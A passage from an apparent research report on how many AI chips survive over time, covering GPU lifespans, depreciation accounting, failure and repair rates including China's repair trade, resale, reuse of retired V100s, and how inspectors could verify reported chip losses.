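A design's time in frontier training is counted from its release, but companies keep buying it for years. A GPU bought 18 months after release would have about 2.4 years left in frontier training if its design followed the median. That is close to Burry's two to three years, and a GPU's time in the most demanding work is probably often that short. But its economic life would continue as long as someone had other work for it.

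Many owners move older GPUs to less demanding work. SiliconANGLE describes a cascade in which a GPU trains large models for its first two years, answers users' requests for the next two, and then handles batch work, which can wait until capacity is free. This is a model of the industry rather than a record of individual chips, and SiliconANGLE still expects cloud companies to settle on a five-year accounting life. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports a similar argument from the research firm Alpine Macro, which estimates that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

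Cloud companies' retirement dates suggest longer economic lives than any of the schedules in the table. By Zeoli's count, Google stopped renting out Nvidia's P100 in September 2026 after about nine years, Microsoft dropped the V100 at eight, and both companies had dropped the older K80 at about seven. He says that none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. But these dates mark when the last few machines were withdrawn, and most of the original chips may have left years earlier. Nvidia also replaced those generations more slowly than it replaces chips now, so the dates may overstate the H100's economic life.

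The H100's record so far also supports this. It reached the market in late 2022, so with the median frontier lifespan it would drop out of the largest training runs in late 2026, when its rental prices were rising.

### What company accounts can tell a chip counter

A chip with a short economic life may move to another job or owner sooner, but it isn't destroyed. If Burry were right about every company in the table, write-downs would erase tens of billions of dollars of profit without changing the number of surviving chips. Resale abroad could later change national stocks, and Alpine Macro expects strong Chinese demand for older chips, including on the black market.

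A long accounting life doesn't show that the chips still run, either. A company can apply a six-year life to a group of servers in which some GPUs have already failed. Chips may also outlast their accounting life. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company's GPUs will at some point be fully depreciated but "we're probably still going to be using them for a while" (quoted in Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*).

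Company accounts still contain some useful clues, the best of which is the gross cost of equipment, meaning what the company originally paid for everything it still has on its books. Amazon (2026) includes fully depreciated equipment in this figure, so an old server doesn't drop out merely because its accounting life has ended. From one year to the next:

*cost of equipment removed = gross cost at the start + purchases − gross cost at the end*

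The gross cost of Meta's servers and network assets rose from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion in 2025. If Meta bought $33 billion of this equipment during the year, it must have removed about $3.4 billion worth. That could be about 110,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, or it could be entirely old CPU servers. The actual purchases are unknown because companies normally report capital spending on all property together.

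Gross cost can still rule out some claims. Brightman estimates that only about a third of the cloud companies' capital spending expands their capacity, while the rest replaces old equipment. The gross cost of Amazon's servers and networking equipment rose from $113.2 billion to $172.5 billion in 2025. If two-thirds of its purchases had replaced machines that had originally cost the same, Amazon would have had to buy about $178 billion of this equipment that year, almost half of the four largest buyers' combined capital spending. Most of the machines that Brightman regards as replaced were therefore probably still on the books. This check is rough because old machines cost less than their replacements.

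Company accounts also include equipment that is not yet depreciating, because depreciation begins when a company puts an asset into service. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet held about $201 billion of assets under construction or not yet in service (Alphabet's figure is from edgar.tools, 2026). Much of that is unfinished buildings, but some may be chips waiting for power, which already count as part of the surviving stock.

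Write-downs are easier to misread. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, explains that American rules require one when the undiscounted cash a company expects from its equipment falls below the equipment's value in its accounts. The company then reduces that value to what a buyer would pay. The test usually covers a group of assets, so a few thousand failed GPUs in a profitable group might never trigger a write-down, while a collapse in rents could trigger one for a data centre where every chip works. An early-retirement charge is better evidence that machines have left service, but it doesn't show whether the owner stored, sold or shredded them.

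Even a full set of company accounts would cover only part of a national stock, and it would group chips by owner instead of location. Private companies often publish no accounts, and smuggled chips are unlikely to be accurately identified in any. The companies that do report rarely give the number of chips, their model or their age.

Rajgopal tried to reconstruct that information for Meta from public data. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have and, by his account, doesn't rent computing power to outsiders. He still had to fill gaps with assumptions, which he published in a spreadsheet. He proposes a "fleet table" that investors could audit. A table that listed chips by model and year of purchase, and recorded why each batch left the fleet, would also give researchers most of what they need to estimate a survival function.

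## What happens to chips that break or are replaced?

Owners remove a chip from its server because it has a fault or because they want the space and power for a newer one. You can't tell from the reason alone whether the country has lost the chip, because a broken chip may be repaired and a working one may be shredded.

### From error message to replacement

Suppose a server with eight H100s reports an error. Nvidia's GPUs log faults under numbered codes, and Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage* lists a response to each of the common ones. The responses range widely:

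- **Code 94**, a memory error that the GPU has confined to one program: restart the program and reset the GPU when convenient.
- **Code 48**, a double-bit memory error, if the GPU then logs an attempt to stop using the bad memory: let the server finish its work, then reset the GPU.
- **Code 74**, an error on the links between GPUs: depending on the details, check the connections and refit them.
- **Code 79**, a GPU that has lost contact with the server: take the server out of use and report the fault to the vendor.

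If a restart or reset doesn't help, technicians have to find out which part has failed. Exxact, a server builder, says on its support page *GPU Hardware Failure* that faults in motherboards, slots and power supplies often make a healthy GPU look dead. It advises customers to refit the card, try it in another slot, and try a working GPU in the original slot. Nvidia's software can stress the whole server for about half an hour. A more thorough Nvidia test, the field diagnostic, is usually necessary before a customer can return anything.

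Removing the part can be heavy work. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SR780a V3 GPU 水迴路維修手冊*, a service guide for a water-cooled H100 and H200 server, calls for two people and a lifting device rated for up to 181 kg. It covers replacing the GPUs' cold plates, the GPU assembly and the baseboard beneath it.

When a chip fails, the operator replaces it with a spare, which hides the loss from outsiders. Suppose a company owns 10,000 GPUs, keeps 500 of them in reserve and permanently loses 100 a year. It can keep 9,500 running for five years while its surviving stock falls by 5%.

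Nvidia doesn't take back every GPU that has had errors. Nvidia's *RMA Policy* (RMA stands for "return merchandise authorisation") sets limits on how much damage a GPU must work around by itself. A GPU that has been replacing bad rows of its main memory with spares qualifies for return if any of these things happens and the field diagnostic confirms it:

- a further row fails in a bank (a block of rows) that has already used eight spares;
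- a row that the GPU has already replaced fails again;
- the GPU has made 512 replacements in all.

Separate limits apply to the smaller memory on the processor. As an additional defence, Blackwell GPUs can switch to a spare memory channel on the third replacement in one bank, if they have one left. Fewer memory errors should therefore lead to a return than on the H100, though Blackwell also has more memory that can fail.

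These limits determine when a GPU can be returned, and a GPU that has passed one may still run. An American owner would send it back, while an owner with nobody to send it to might keep using it despite more crashes. The same fault could therefore be recorded as a failure in one country but not in another.

BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, gives the normal warranty as three years, during which Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU. Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023) describes the company's work on returned GPUs, which includes reproducing the failure and looking for its cause. If Nvidia repairs a returned GPU and sends it to another customer, the global stock of working chips does not shrink.

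Nvidia's accounts can be used to estimate roughly how many GPUs fail under warranty. Nvidia (2026) used $589 million of its provision for returns and warranty claims in the six months to 26 July 2026, up from $236 million a year earlier. Nvidia (2026) also reported a gross margin of 75% for the second of those two quarters, so a GPU that sells for $30,000 costs it about $7,500. At that cost, $589 million would pay for about 79,000 GPUs, or 157,000 a year. Epoch AI's model estimates that Nvidia had delivered about 6.8 million H100, H200 and Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, which implies a replacement rate of about 2.3% a year.

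The true rate is probably lower, because the provision also covers networking equipment and other products, and Nvidia has delivered many more GPUs since October 2025. Some of the money may have gone on repairs, which cost less than new GPUs, so the return rate could be higher than this without any more chips being lost. The estimate is still consistent with Delta's H100 replacements, which imply a rate of up to 3% a year, and it is based on far more chips.

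### Which faults end a chip's life

After the warranty expires, the owner must pay for a repair, buy a replacement or scrap the module. According to Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*, workshops can fix or replace fans, thermal paste, connectors and power components, redo solder joints, and fix some memory faults. It isn't possible to repair a cracked die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) or an interposer (the thin layer that connects the die to its memory) whose layers have come apart.

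Most of the repairable parts are on the circuit board or in the cooling system. The faults that can't be repaired are inside the package that holds the processor and, in the H100, its memory. Both H100s that Delta's operators replaced had memory faults, so workshops may repair fewer H100s than the list of repairable parts suggests, although two chips are a very small sample.

### The repair trade in China

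Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so other companies repair them instead. In July 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen small firms were offering repairs, citing two of them in Shenzhen. They mostly fixed H100s, along with A100s and other chips. Buying, selling and repairing these GPUs is legal in China, but the people Reuters interviewed wouldn't give their names because they feared attention from the US or Chinese government.

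The two firms described their businesses in some detail:

| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 15 years of repairing gaming GPUs; AI chips since late 2024 | Rented out GPUs until 2025 |
| Volume | Up to 500 AI chips a month | Up to 200 a month |
| Price per repair | 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) | About 10% of the GPU's original price |

The first firm also has a room for up to 256 servers, where it simulates a customer's data centre to test its repairs. Repair work typically includes testing software, repairing fans, finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts.

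Together, the two firms could repair at most 8,400 chips a year. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* reaches its much larger number by assuming that the other firms repair about as many chips. If all twelve firms repaired 500 chips a month, the total would be 72,000 a year. But Reuters gives volumes for only two firms, and the second repairs less than half as many as the first.

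Reuters' industry sources also said that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If China had half a million restricted GPUs, that would mean 100,000 to 250,000 repairs a year, many more than even TechRadar's extrapolation. Either most broken chips never reach these firms or GPUs last longer than the sources estimate. People who sell repairs have some reason to predict many repairs, though the sources said that some chips had been running around the clock for years and were failing more often.

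Nvidia disputes that this kind of repair works. A spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has an interest in discouraging the trade, and customers probably wouldn't keep paying for repairs that failed. But nobody has published the share of chips that these workshops successfully repair, which is the figure most needed to estimate how many chips remain in use.

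Repair makes the most economic sense where replacements are scarce. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives a black-market price of $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100, so a repair at the first firm's prices would cost 3% to 6% as much as another chip. An American owner whose H100 fails under warranty has no reason to pay for a repair. After the warranty ends, the owner can buy a replacement on the open market, and may not bother to repair a chip worth much less.

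The supply of AI chips in China stayed tight in 2026. James (2026) reported in June, in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, reported that small, tightly controlled shipments of Nvidia chips had resumed by September. The shortage continued, and Downing (2026) reported in November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that a black-market rack of B300s cost $2.8 million.

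The rise in A100 prices shows how a shortage can make more broken chips worth repairing. If the servers that James describes hold eight GPUs each, the price per GPU rose from about $3,400 to $10,000. A repair costing $1,400 to $2,800 would have been 41% to 82% of the GPU's value before the rise, but only 14% to 27% after it. These percentages are rough because black-market quotes are unreliable. TechSpot's 2025 price for a single A100 was $20,000 to $30,000.

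To see what repair does to a national stock, let *f* be the yearly rate at which chips develop faults that stop them working until someone repairs them, and *r* the share of those chips that workshops save. The hazard rate is then:

*h = f × (1 − r)*

With f at 0.09, as in the earlier examples, and without repairs, 70% of the stock remains four years after a supply cut-off. If workshops repair half the broken chips, 84% remains, and if they repair nine in ten, 96% does. Before the cut-off, while purchases are growing 2.5-fold a year, repairing half the broken chips raises the surviving share of all the computing power ever sold only from 91% to 95%.

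However, workshops need spare parts, and a full embargo could cut those off too. The workshops would then probably have to take parts from other dead modules, which would limit how many they could repair.

### Where working chips go

Most owners who stop using a working chip for its original purpose can move it to less demanding work, sell it at home or abroad, or scrap it.

Moving a replaced chip to other work is often the easiest option. Centrum.cz's *Chcete pořádně vydělat?* (2026) reports the cloud company CoreWeave's explanation that customers still rent its A100s because the old clusters are already installed, powered and earning a known return, while new capacity is scarce. Alpine Macro's analysts, quoted by Ma, add that the latest hardware helps with inference but is often not essential, because an owner can use more chips instead of better ones.

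Owners who sell usually go through brokers or firms that dispose of business equipment, which may test and refurbish the chips before finding buyers. Compute Exchange (2026), which opened a marketplace for used GPUs in July, offers independent testing so that buyers can check a chip's condition before they pay. It reports requests for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, mostly H100s and A100s. The company made this claim while advertising its launch, and it doesn't show how many chips were sold.

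Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) estimates that AI upgrades will push $4.2 billion worth of business GPUs onto the second-hand market in 2025 and 2026. The company, which follows the used-hardware market, gives used A100 prices of $2,800 to $4,500. If all of these GPUs were A100s, there would be 0.9 to 1.5 million of them, with a third to a half of the computing power that Epoch AI attributed to the whole Ampere generation in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with CoreWeave renting out A100s until 2029, or with AWS never having retired an A100 server. The number would be much smaller if many of the GPUs were H100s, which Standard Mobile Company says are already reaching brokers.

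There is even less public information about scrapping. Titan's operators sent its parts for recycling, but its GPUs were of little use to anyone else. A working H100 is worth thousands of dollars, so a disposal firm hired to shred one has a reason to sell it instead. An owner's record that a chip was sent for scrap is therefore weak evidence that it was destroyed.

Used chips can also cross borders. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate includes chips and servers physically moved into China but excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. A smuggled used server adds to China's stock just as a new one would, but its original sale is in another country's figures and may be several years old.

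### Is there a large resale market?

Nvidia's answer to doubts about chip lifespans depends on buyers for old chips. The note published by Princeton CITP, by Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs its technology policy clinic, sets three conditions that would have to hold for resale to justify accounting lives of five or six years:

1. There must be enough buyers to absorb the old chips at reasonable prices. Kshirsagar thinks there aren't, because Nvidia sells more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year and the market for used ones is a fraction of that size. Most businesses rent AI services instead of running their own chips.
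2. New chips must not arrive faster than buyers can absorb the old ones. He compares Nvidia's frequent releases to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year.
3. Rents must be high enough to show that customers want old chips. In December 2025, an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35, which he says was little more than the cost of running them.

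He adds that used chips need power, cooling and skilled staff, so the companies able to buy them are largely the ones selling them.

The third condition looks more likely to be met now than when he wrote, because rents rose in 2026. Even A100s cost more to rent than at the start of the year, according to figures from the price tracker Ornn Data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that short-notice rental capacity had sold out. Even the December rents were several times the $0.40 an hour that Zeoli gives as the cash cost of running a GPU, so Kshirsagar must have counted more costs than Zeoli did.

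His other two conditions are harder to test, since a small resale market could mean either that buyers don't want old chips or that owners find them too useful to sell. The rise in rents suggests that owners had good reason to keep them in 2026. If a surplus of new chips appears, sales of used ones could grow quickly and would test his argument better.

Even Kshirsagar expects that old chips will sell, though at prices too low to justify how companies account for them, so his argument is not a reason to lower a count of surviving chips.

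### What each path does to the count

How a broken or replaced chip affects an estimate of the national total depends on what happens to the chip and which records the researcher uses. Nvidia charges warranty replacements to its warranty provision, so they don't add to its revenue, and Epoch AI's revenue-based method shouldn't count them. A researcher who adds up shipments or customs records might count both the dead chip and its replacement.

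| Path | Real effect on the country's stock | Likely error in a count based on sales or shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired at home | None | None |
| Replaced free under warranty | None: one chip leaves and another arrives | Too high by one if the replacement counts as a new sale |
| Replaced with a new purchase, old chip scrapped | None overall | Too high by one, unless the researcher subtracts the old chip |
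| Moved to lighter work | None | None, unless the researcher treats retirement as a loss |
| Resold at home | None | Too high by one if the second sale also counts |
| Resold abroad | Down by one here, up by one in the other country | Too high here and too low there |
| Scrapped | Down by one | Too high by one |
| Reported as scrapped, but sold at home | None | Too low by one if the researcher believes the report |

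Suppose American data centres buy 100,000 H100s. Over the next four years, 4,000 of them develop faults that a reset can't fix. Nvidia replaces 2,500 free of charge, local workshops repair 900, and the owners scrap 600.

Owners also retire 30,000 working chips. They move 12,000 to lighter work, sell 10,000 to other American companies, sell 5,000 abroad and send 3,000 to a disposal firm. The firm shreds 2,000 and quietly sells the other 1,000 to an American buyer.

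The United States has lost 600 scrapped chips, 5,000 exported chips and 2,000 shredded chips, so 92,400 remain. The 5,000 are now in other countries' stocks, and the world has lost only 2,600. Researchers could reach very different totals for the United States from the same events:

| What the researcher does | Estimated stock | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the chips that customers paid Nvidia for | 100,000 | +7,600 |
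| Adds up shipments, including free replacements | 102,500 | +10,100 |
| Adds up shipments and all second-hand sales at home | 113,500 | +21,100 |
| Subtracts every failure and every retirement from the chips sold | 66,000 | −26,400 |
| Subtracts the chips scrapped, exported and sent for shredding | 91,400 | −1,000 |

Treating every failed or retired chip as gone causes the largest error. The last method is nearly right, but it requires records of what happened to each batch after it left service, and it depends on the disposal firm reporting this accurately.

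Now suppose a country under embargo holds the same 100,000 chips, and the same 4,000 fail. Nvidia replaces none of them. The owners can't buy newer chips, so they retire nothing and sell nothing abroad. If nobody in the country can repair the failed chips, 96,000 remain after four years. If workshops repair 60% of them, the same share as for the American chips that Nvidia didn't replace, 98,400 remain. In both cases, the embargoed country keeps more of its original chips than the United States does, although the United States can replace what it loses.

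## Could retired chips do useful AI work again?

A country under embargo may also hold chips that their owners retired before the embargo began. Switching these chips back on raises the number of chips in use but not the surviving stock. An analyst who had subtracted retired chips would then underestimate the country's computing power. The size of the error depends on how fast the old chips are, how much electricity they need and whether current software still runs on them.

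### A cluster built from used parts

The best evidence on whether retired chips can do useful AI work comes from Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who ran language models for a year on a cluster of 128 second-hand GPUs. They built the DumpsterCluster, as they call it, entirely from second-hand parts, including the CPUs, circuit boards and network cards. It has sixteen servers with eight GPUs each. The GPUs are V100s with 16 GB of memory, a 2017 design with a launch price of $10,000, though Cao and colleagues count its age from May 2018.

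Cao and colleagues paid $215 for each V100 in May 2024 and $170 two months later. Their whole cluster cost about $32,000, roughly the price of one new H100 that year. By March 2026, a buyer could get V100s in bulk for about $60 each and build the same cluster for about $22,000. The cost of the GPUs had fallen from around $25,000 to $7,700, so the cost of the other parts must have risen from about $7,000 to $14,000. Cao and colleagues don't explain the rise. A GPU is useless without a server, so a count of bare V100s overstates the value of a stockpile.

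The A100, the generation after the V100, has held its value better. The 40 GB version fell from $12,000 in May 2020 to $1,900 in March 2026, losing 84% in almost six years, while the V100 lost 99.4% in almost eight. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to each series and concluded that GPUs lose value faster as they age. The curves fit the data almost perfectly, but extending the A100 curve by two years gives a price of about $10 in March 2028. That is hard to believe, because CoreWeave has rented out A100s until 2029 and A100 servers have tripled in price in China.

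### How many V100s match one H100?

The V100's main handicap is its small memory. Llama 3.1 70B, the larger of the two models tested, has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At 16 bits each, they take up about 140 GB, which fits on two H100s with 80 GB each but requires at least nine V100s with 16 GB each. Chips that share a model must pass data to each other, and the V100's links carry 300 GB a second, compared with the H100's 900.

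Most software for running models splits each layer across several GPUs, which have to exchange partial results at every layer. This works well on chips with fast links. Cao and colleagues wrote their own software, which gives each GPU at least one whole layer and sends only the finished result to the next GPU. Traffic between GPUs is then about 3 GB a second, far below what the links can carry. The servers' CPUs move the data while the GPUs are still computing, so the GPUs spend little time waiting.

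On peak speed for 16-bit numbers, about eight V100s equal one H100 (125 trillion operations a second against 989 trillion). The tests measured tokens per second instead, a token being a short piece of text. They used three kinds of work and two sizes of model. Dividing the results by the number of chips shows how many V100s it took to match one H100:

| Work | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
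|---|---|---|
| Long prompts, short answers | 17 | 210 |
| Real chat conversations | 55 | 24 |
| Short prompts, long answers | 181 | 65 |

In every test, the V100s fell further behind newer chips than their peak speeds imply, and in the worst test the gap was 26 times as large as implied. With long prompts, which Cao and colleagues focus on, the gap grows steeply with the size of the model. On the small model, their 128 V100s processed about 224,000 tokens a second, against 63,000 for a single B200. On the large one, they processed 1,512, against about 19,900 for eight H100s and 37,000 for eight B200s. Memory and the links between chips probably explain much of this. Once the large model's parameters are loaded, 16 V100s have about 116 GB left for users' requests, while eight H100s have 500 GB.

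But the gap narrows as models get larger in the other two kinds of work, and Cao and colleagues don't say why. It would be rash to extrapolate from these tests to the much larger models companies now sell.

The results for the full cluster are exactly 32 times those for four GPUs, or eight times those for 16, so Cao and colleagues probably scaled them up from the smaller groups. That is reasonable if each group serves its own users, but they also report that going from four GPUs to 128 raised the small model's throughput by a factor of only 7.6. With that scaling, the whole cluster would process about 53,000 tokens a second, fewer than one B200. The H100 results also come from an old version of the standard software, and a newer one would probably widen the H100's lead.

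### Electricity

Old chips use far more electricity for the same work. On China's average electricity supply, Cao and colleagues calculate that V100s emit about 3.7 times as much carbon per token as B200s with the small model, and about 41 times as much with the large one. Nearly all of that carbon comes from running the chips. For the large model, their figures imply that V100s use about 1.7 kWh per million tokens, compared with 0.04 kWh for B200s.

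The true gap may be larger. The study's results imply that each V100, including its share of the server, draws about 60 watts in all six tests, although the V100's rated maximum is 300 watts. The same calculation gives about 420 watts for an H100, or 60% of its maximum. If the V100s also ran at 60% of their maximum, they would use three times as much electricity as the study assumes, and the gap for the large model would be about 120-fold.

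By the study's figures, V100s can still cover their costs. With American electricity at $0.12 per kWh, processing long prompts with the large model on V100s costs $0.26 per million tokens over three years, counting the GPUs and their power. Second-hand H100s cost $0.09. Companies that sell access to such models charge about $0.88. Tripling the V100s' electricity cost would raise their total to about $0.66. With the small model and cheaper Chinese power, Cao and colleagues find V100s up to six times cheaper than H100s.

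The study's comparison with new hardware is less fair. It reports that V100s deliver 3.2 times as many tokens per dollar as B200s with the large model, but it compares the price of bare V100s with that of a complete B200 system. The whole V100 cluster would cost $22,000, and at that price the advantage almost disappears.

### What broke in a year

Cao and colleagues logged 58 incidents in the cluster's year of operation. A restart or reset fixed 50 of them. The other eight needed new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU.

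They divide the eight replacements by 128 GPUs to get an annual failure rate of 6.25%, but only one of the replaced parts was a GPU. That makes the GPU failure rate 0.8% a year, the same as for Delta's much younger H100s, although a single failure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.02% to 4.4%. The CPUs failed much more often. Each server has two, so if the log covers all 16 of the cluster's servers, five of 32 CPUs failed, or 16%. Anyone who brings old GPUs back into use may run out of working servers before running out of GPUs.

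The 0.8% is still one of the few figures for GPUs that have already been used for a full term in a data centre. Two things make it lower than it would be for retired chips in general. First, Cao and colleagues stress-tested the parts before installing them and threw out the bad ones, though they don't report how many, and sellers had probably already discarded the dead GPUs. Second, if the V100s really drew only 60 watts, they ran cool, and heat is one of the better-established causes of early failure.

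For a national count, chips rejected in testing could matter more than those that fail later. Suppose a country tests a million retired V100s, rejects one in ten, and loses 0.8% of the rest each year. Testing would remove 100,000 chips and four years of use would remove about 30,000 more, leaving about 870,000.

Cao and colleagues installed 10% more GPUs than they needed, citing the Titan study, in which roughly 90% of GPUs survived five years. They present their own figure of 6.25% as consistent with this, but it covers mostly CPUs over one year, while the Titan figure covers GPUs over five years.

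### A million returned chips

The table scales this up to a million retired chips of each generation. The power figures are based on every chip running at its rated maximum (300 watts for the V100, 400 for the A100 and 700 for the H100), plus 20% for cooling and other overheads, following Cao and colleagues. They exclude the power used by the rest of the server.

| One million retired | H100e at peak speed | H100s they match in the six tests | Power |
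|---|---|---|---|
| V100s | 126,000 | 5,000 to 60,000 | 360 MW |
| A100s | 315,000 | 420,000 to 650,000 | 480 MW |
| H100s | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 840 MW |

A million V100s would add 126,000 H100e, equal to about 11% of the computing power that Chinese firms bought from 2022 to 2025, according to the earlier reconstruction. The figure is about half as large on the 8-bit measure that Epoch AI uses, because the H100 doubles its speed on 8-bit numbers and the V100 doesn't. The tests suggest the V100s would add even less for running models, since H100s would need between 4 and 50 MW to do the same work.

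The A100 has less than a third of the H100's peak speed, but in the tests it took only 1.5 to 2.4 A100s (the 80 GB version) to match an H100. A million A100s would do the work of roughly half a million H100s, so counting them in H100e understates what they could contribute to running models if returned to service. Cao and colleagues find that, for the large model, used A100s are the cheapest option in several of their comparisons, ahead of V100s and H100s.

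Few A100s or H100s are in storage yet. Epoch AI's estimate for the Ampere generation at the end of 2024 is equivalent to about 2.6 million A100s, and the evidence on rents suggests that most owners are still using them. Owners have retired only the V100 in large numbers, and it is worth the least of the three. Retired chips could add more computing power as newer generations leave service. If a country kept a million H100s after retiring them, putting them back to work would add nearly as much computing power as the reconstruction's total for China. A million is less than a quarter of the 4.3 million H100s and H200s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by October 2025.

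Electricity limits the reuse of retired chips. A V100 running at full power uses about 3,150 kWh a year, including overheads, which costs $380 at the American price, six times the price of the chip. Where electricity is short, the 360 MW needed to run a million V100s could instead run about 430,000 H100s, so an embargoed country would turn to its V100s only after powering all its better chips. But if it had spare electricity and couldn't get new chips, the H100's advantage would be no reason to leave its V100s idle.

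### Which old chips does current software support?

A GPU needs several layers of software. The driver lets the operating system control the chip. CUDA, Nvidia's set of tools for writing GPU programs, sits on top of the driver. Most AI developers work one level higher, with a framework such as PyTorch. Support for a chip can end at each level separately, and for the V100 it is ending at all of them.

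Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that CUDA 13.0 can no longer build programs for the V100's generation, Volta, or anything older. Programs built with earlier versions still run. Driver branch 580 is the last to support the V100, and Nvidia was still updating it in June 2026. According to Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*, that support ends in June 2028, about eleven years after the V100's release.

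Other developers have followed Nvidia in reducing support for older chips. According to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*, an Nvidia library no longer worked on Volta, and keeping support would have meant never updating that library. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) announced in September that version 2.14 would be the last with a ready-made build for the V100. After that, V100 users will have to compile PyTorch themselves with older Nvidia tools, and the developers will keep testing that this is possible. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, now requires a newer chip than the V100.

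| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can current CUDA build for it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia drivers | Branch 580 only, until June 2028 | Current | Current |
| Ready-made PyTorch | Up to version 2.14 | Yes | Yes |
| Current vLLM | No | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia doesn't look close to dropping support for the A100. It extended a new programming feature to the A100's generation (*CUDA 13.2 Introduces Enhanced CUDA Tile Support and New Python Features*) and used the A100 and H100 as targets in an example (*CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support*). Nvidia removed the V100 from its tools for building software about eight years after the chip's release. On the same schedule, the A100 would lose this support around 2028 and the H100 around 2030, but Nvidia has announced nothing that points to those dates.

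A chip still works after its software support ends, but it becomes harder to use. Its owner can keep an old copy of the software indefinitely, without security fixes or ready-made support for new kinds of model. In the forum thread *Support for V100 (sm 70) on vllm 0.20*, a user couldn't install a recent vLLM on V100s, and an automated reply recommended version 0.18 or earlier. Volunteers have also written software for unsupported chips. haohervchb's *GooseLLM* is a version of vLLM adapted for the V100, and the DumpsterCluster's operators wrote their own serving program. A government that wanted to use its old chips again could pay engineers to do the same work, which would be needed only once for each chip generation.

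### Running models and training them

Retired chips are much better suited to running models than to training large ones. A cluster that runs models can divide its chips into small groups, each holding a copy of the model and serving different users. If one V100 fails, only its group of 16 stops.

In frontier training, the V100's slow links would slow the constant exchange of updates between chips, and one failure can send the whole job back to its last saved copy. The Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. Matching the peak speed of those H100s would take about 130,000 V100s, which would have an incident about every nine minutes at the rate of the DumpsterCluster, where 128 GPUs had 58 incidents a year. Engineers could lose less work at each stop by saving copies more often, and they could still train smaller models on smaller groups of V100s. V100s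 trained frontier models when the chips were new, but those models needed far less computing power than today's.

Newer generations would have fewer of these problems. The A100's links carry 600 GB a second, twice the V100's, and its 80 GB version has five times the memory. H100s returned to service could go straight back to the kind of work Meta used them for in 2024, if the country also had the servers, a fast network and about 14 MW of power, including overheads, for every 16,384 chips.

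## How could an inspector confirm that a chip is gone?

Suppose an agreement limits how many AI chips each state may hold, or requires each state to account for its chips. A state will want to take burned-out chips off its list. But if it falsely reports a loss, the official count will omit a chip that still works.

Suppose a state declares 1,000,000 chips and receives no more. Each year 3% of its chips fail permanently, but it reports losses of 9%.

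| End of year | Chips that remain | Chips the state reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970,000 | 910,000 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 941,000 | 828,000 | 113,000 |
| 3 | 913,000 | 754,000 | 159,000 |

After three years, there would be nearly ten times as many unreported chips as the 16,384 H100s Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.

An inspector who knew the true failure rate would notice extra failures at once. If a million chips each have an independent 3% chance of failing in the first year, about 30,000 will fail, with a standard deviation of only about 170, so chance could not explain 60,000 more. But the inspector doesn't know the true rate, and measured rates run from under 1% a year for Delta's young GPUs to about 20% for Titan's older cards. A claimed rate of 9% (the expected 30,000 failures plus the extra 60,000) looks high for young chips with vendor support, but would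 be hard to dismiss for ageing chips that nobody can repair.

### Measuring the true rate

Inspectors could estimate the failure rate by following a random sample of chips. If they followed about 4,600 chips for a year and 3% failed, they would know the annual rate to within about half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. For a stock of a million chips, an error of half a point a year still adds up to about 14,000 chips over three years. Inspectors could therefore catch a state that reported three times its real losses, but not one that exaggerated them slightly.

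Failure rates by model and age would help an inspector more than a single average. Suppose 600,000 of the chips are young and fail at 1% a year, while 400,000 are old and fail at 6%. The average is 3%. A claim that 9% of the young chips had failed would stand out far more than a claim of 9% overall. The breakdown also protects an honest state from false suspicion, because if no new chips arrive, the young ones grow old and the overall rate could double without any cheating.

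Operators' logs, like the ones from Delta, can show whether a chip had faults before its owner reported it dead. A list of 90,000 dead chips whose logs show no faults would deserve a closer look. But the operator keeps the logs and could alter them, and some chips fail without warning.

Repair records are more independent when the repairer is abroad. A chip returned to Nvidia under warranty, for example, leaves a record outside the owner's country. An inspector would need such records most in a state under embargo, but that state has no warranty returns, and its repair records come from workshops under its own jurisdiction.

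All of these records make a claimed loss more or less plausible, but none of them shows where a particular chip is.

### Counting every chip until its destruction is certified

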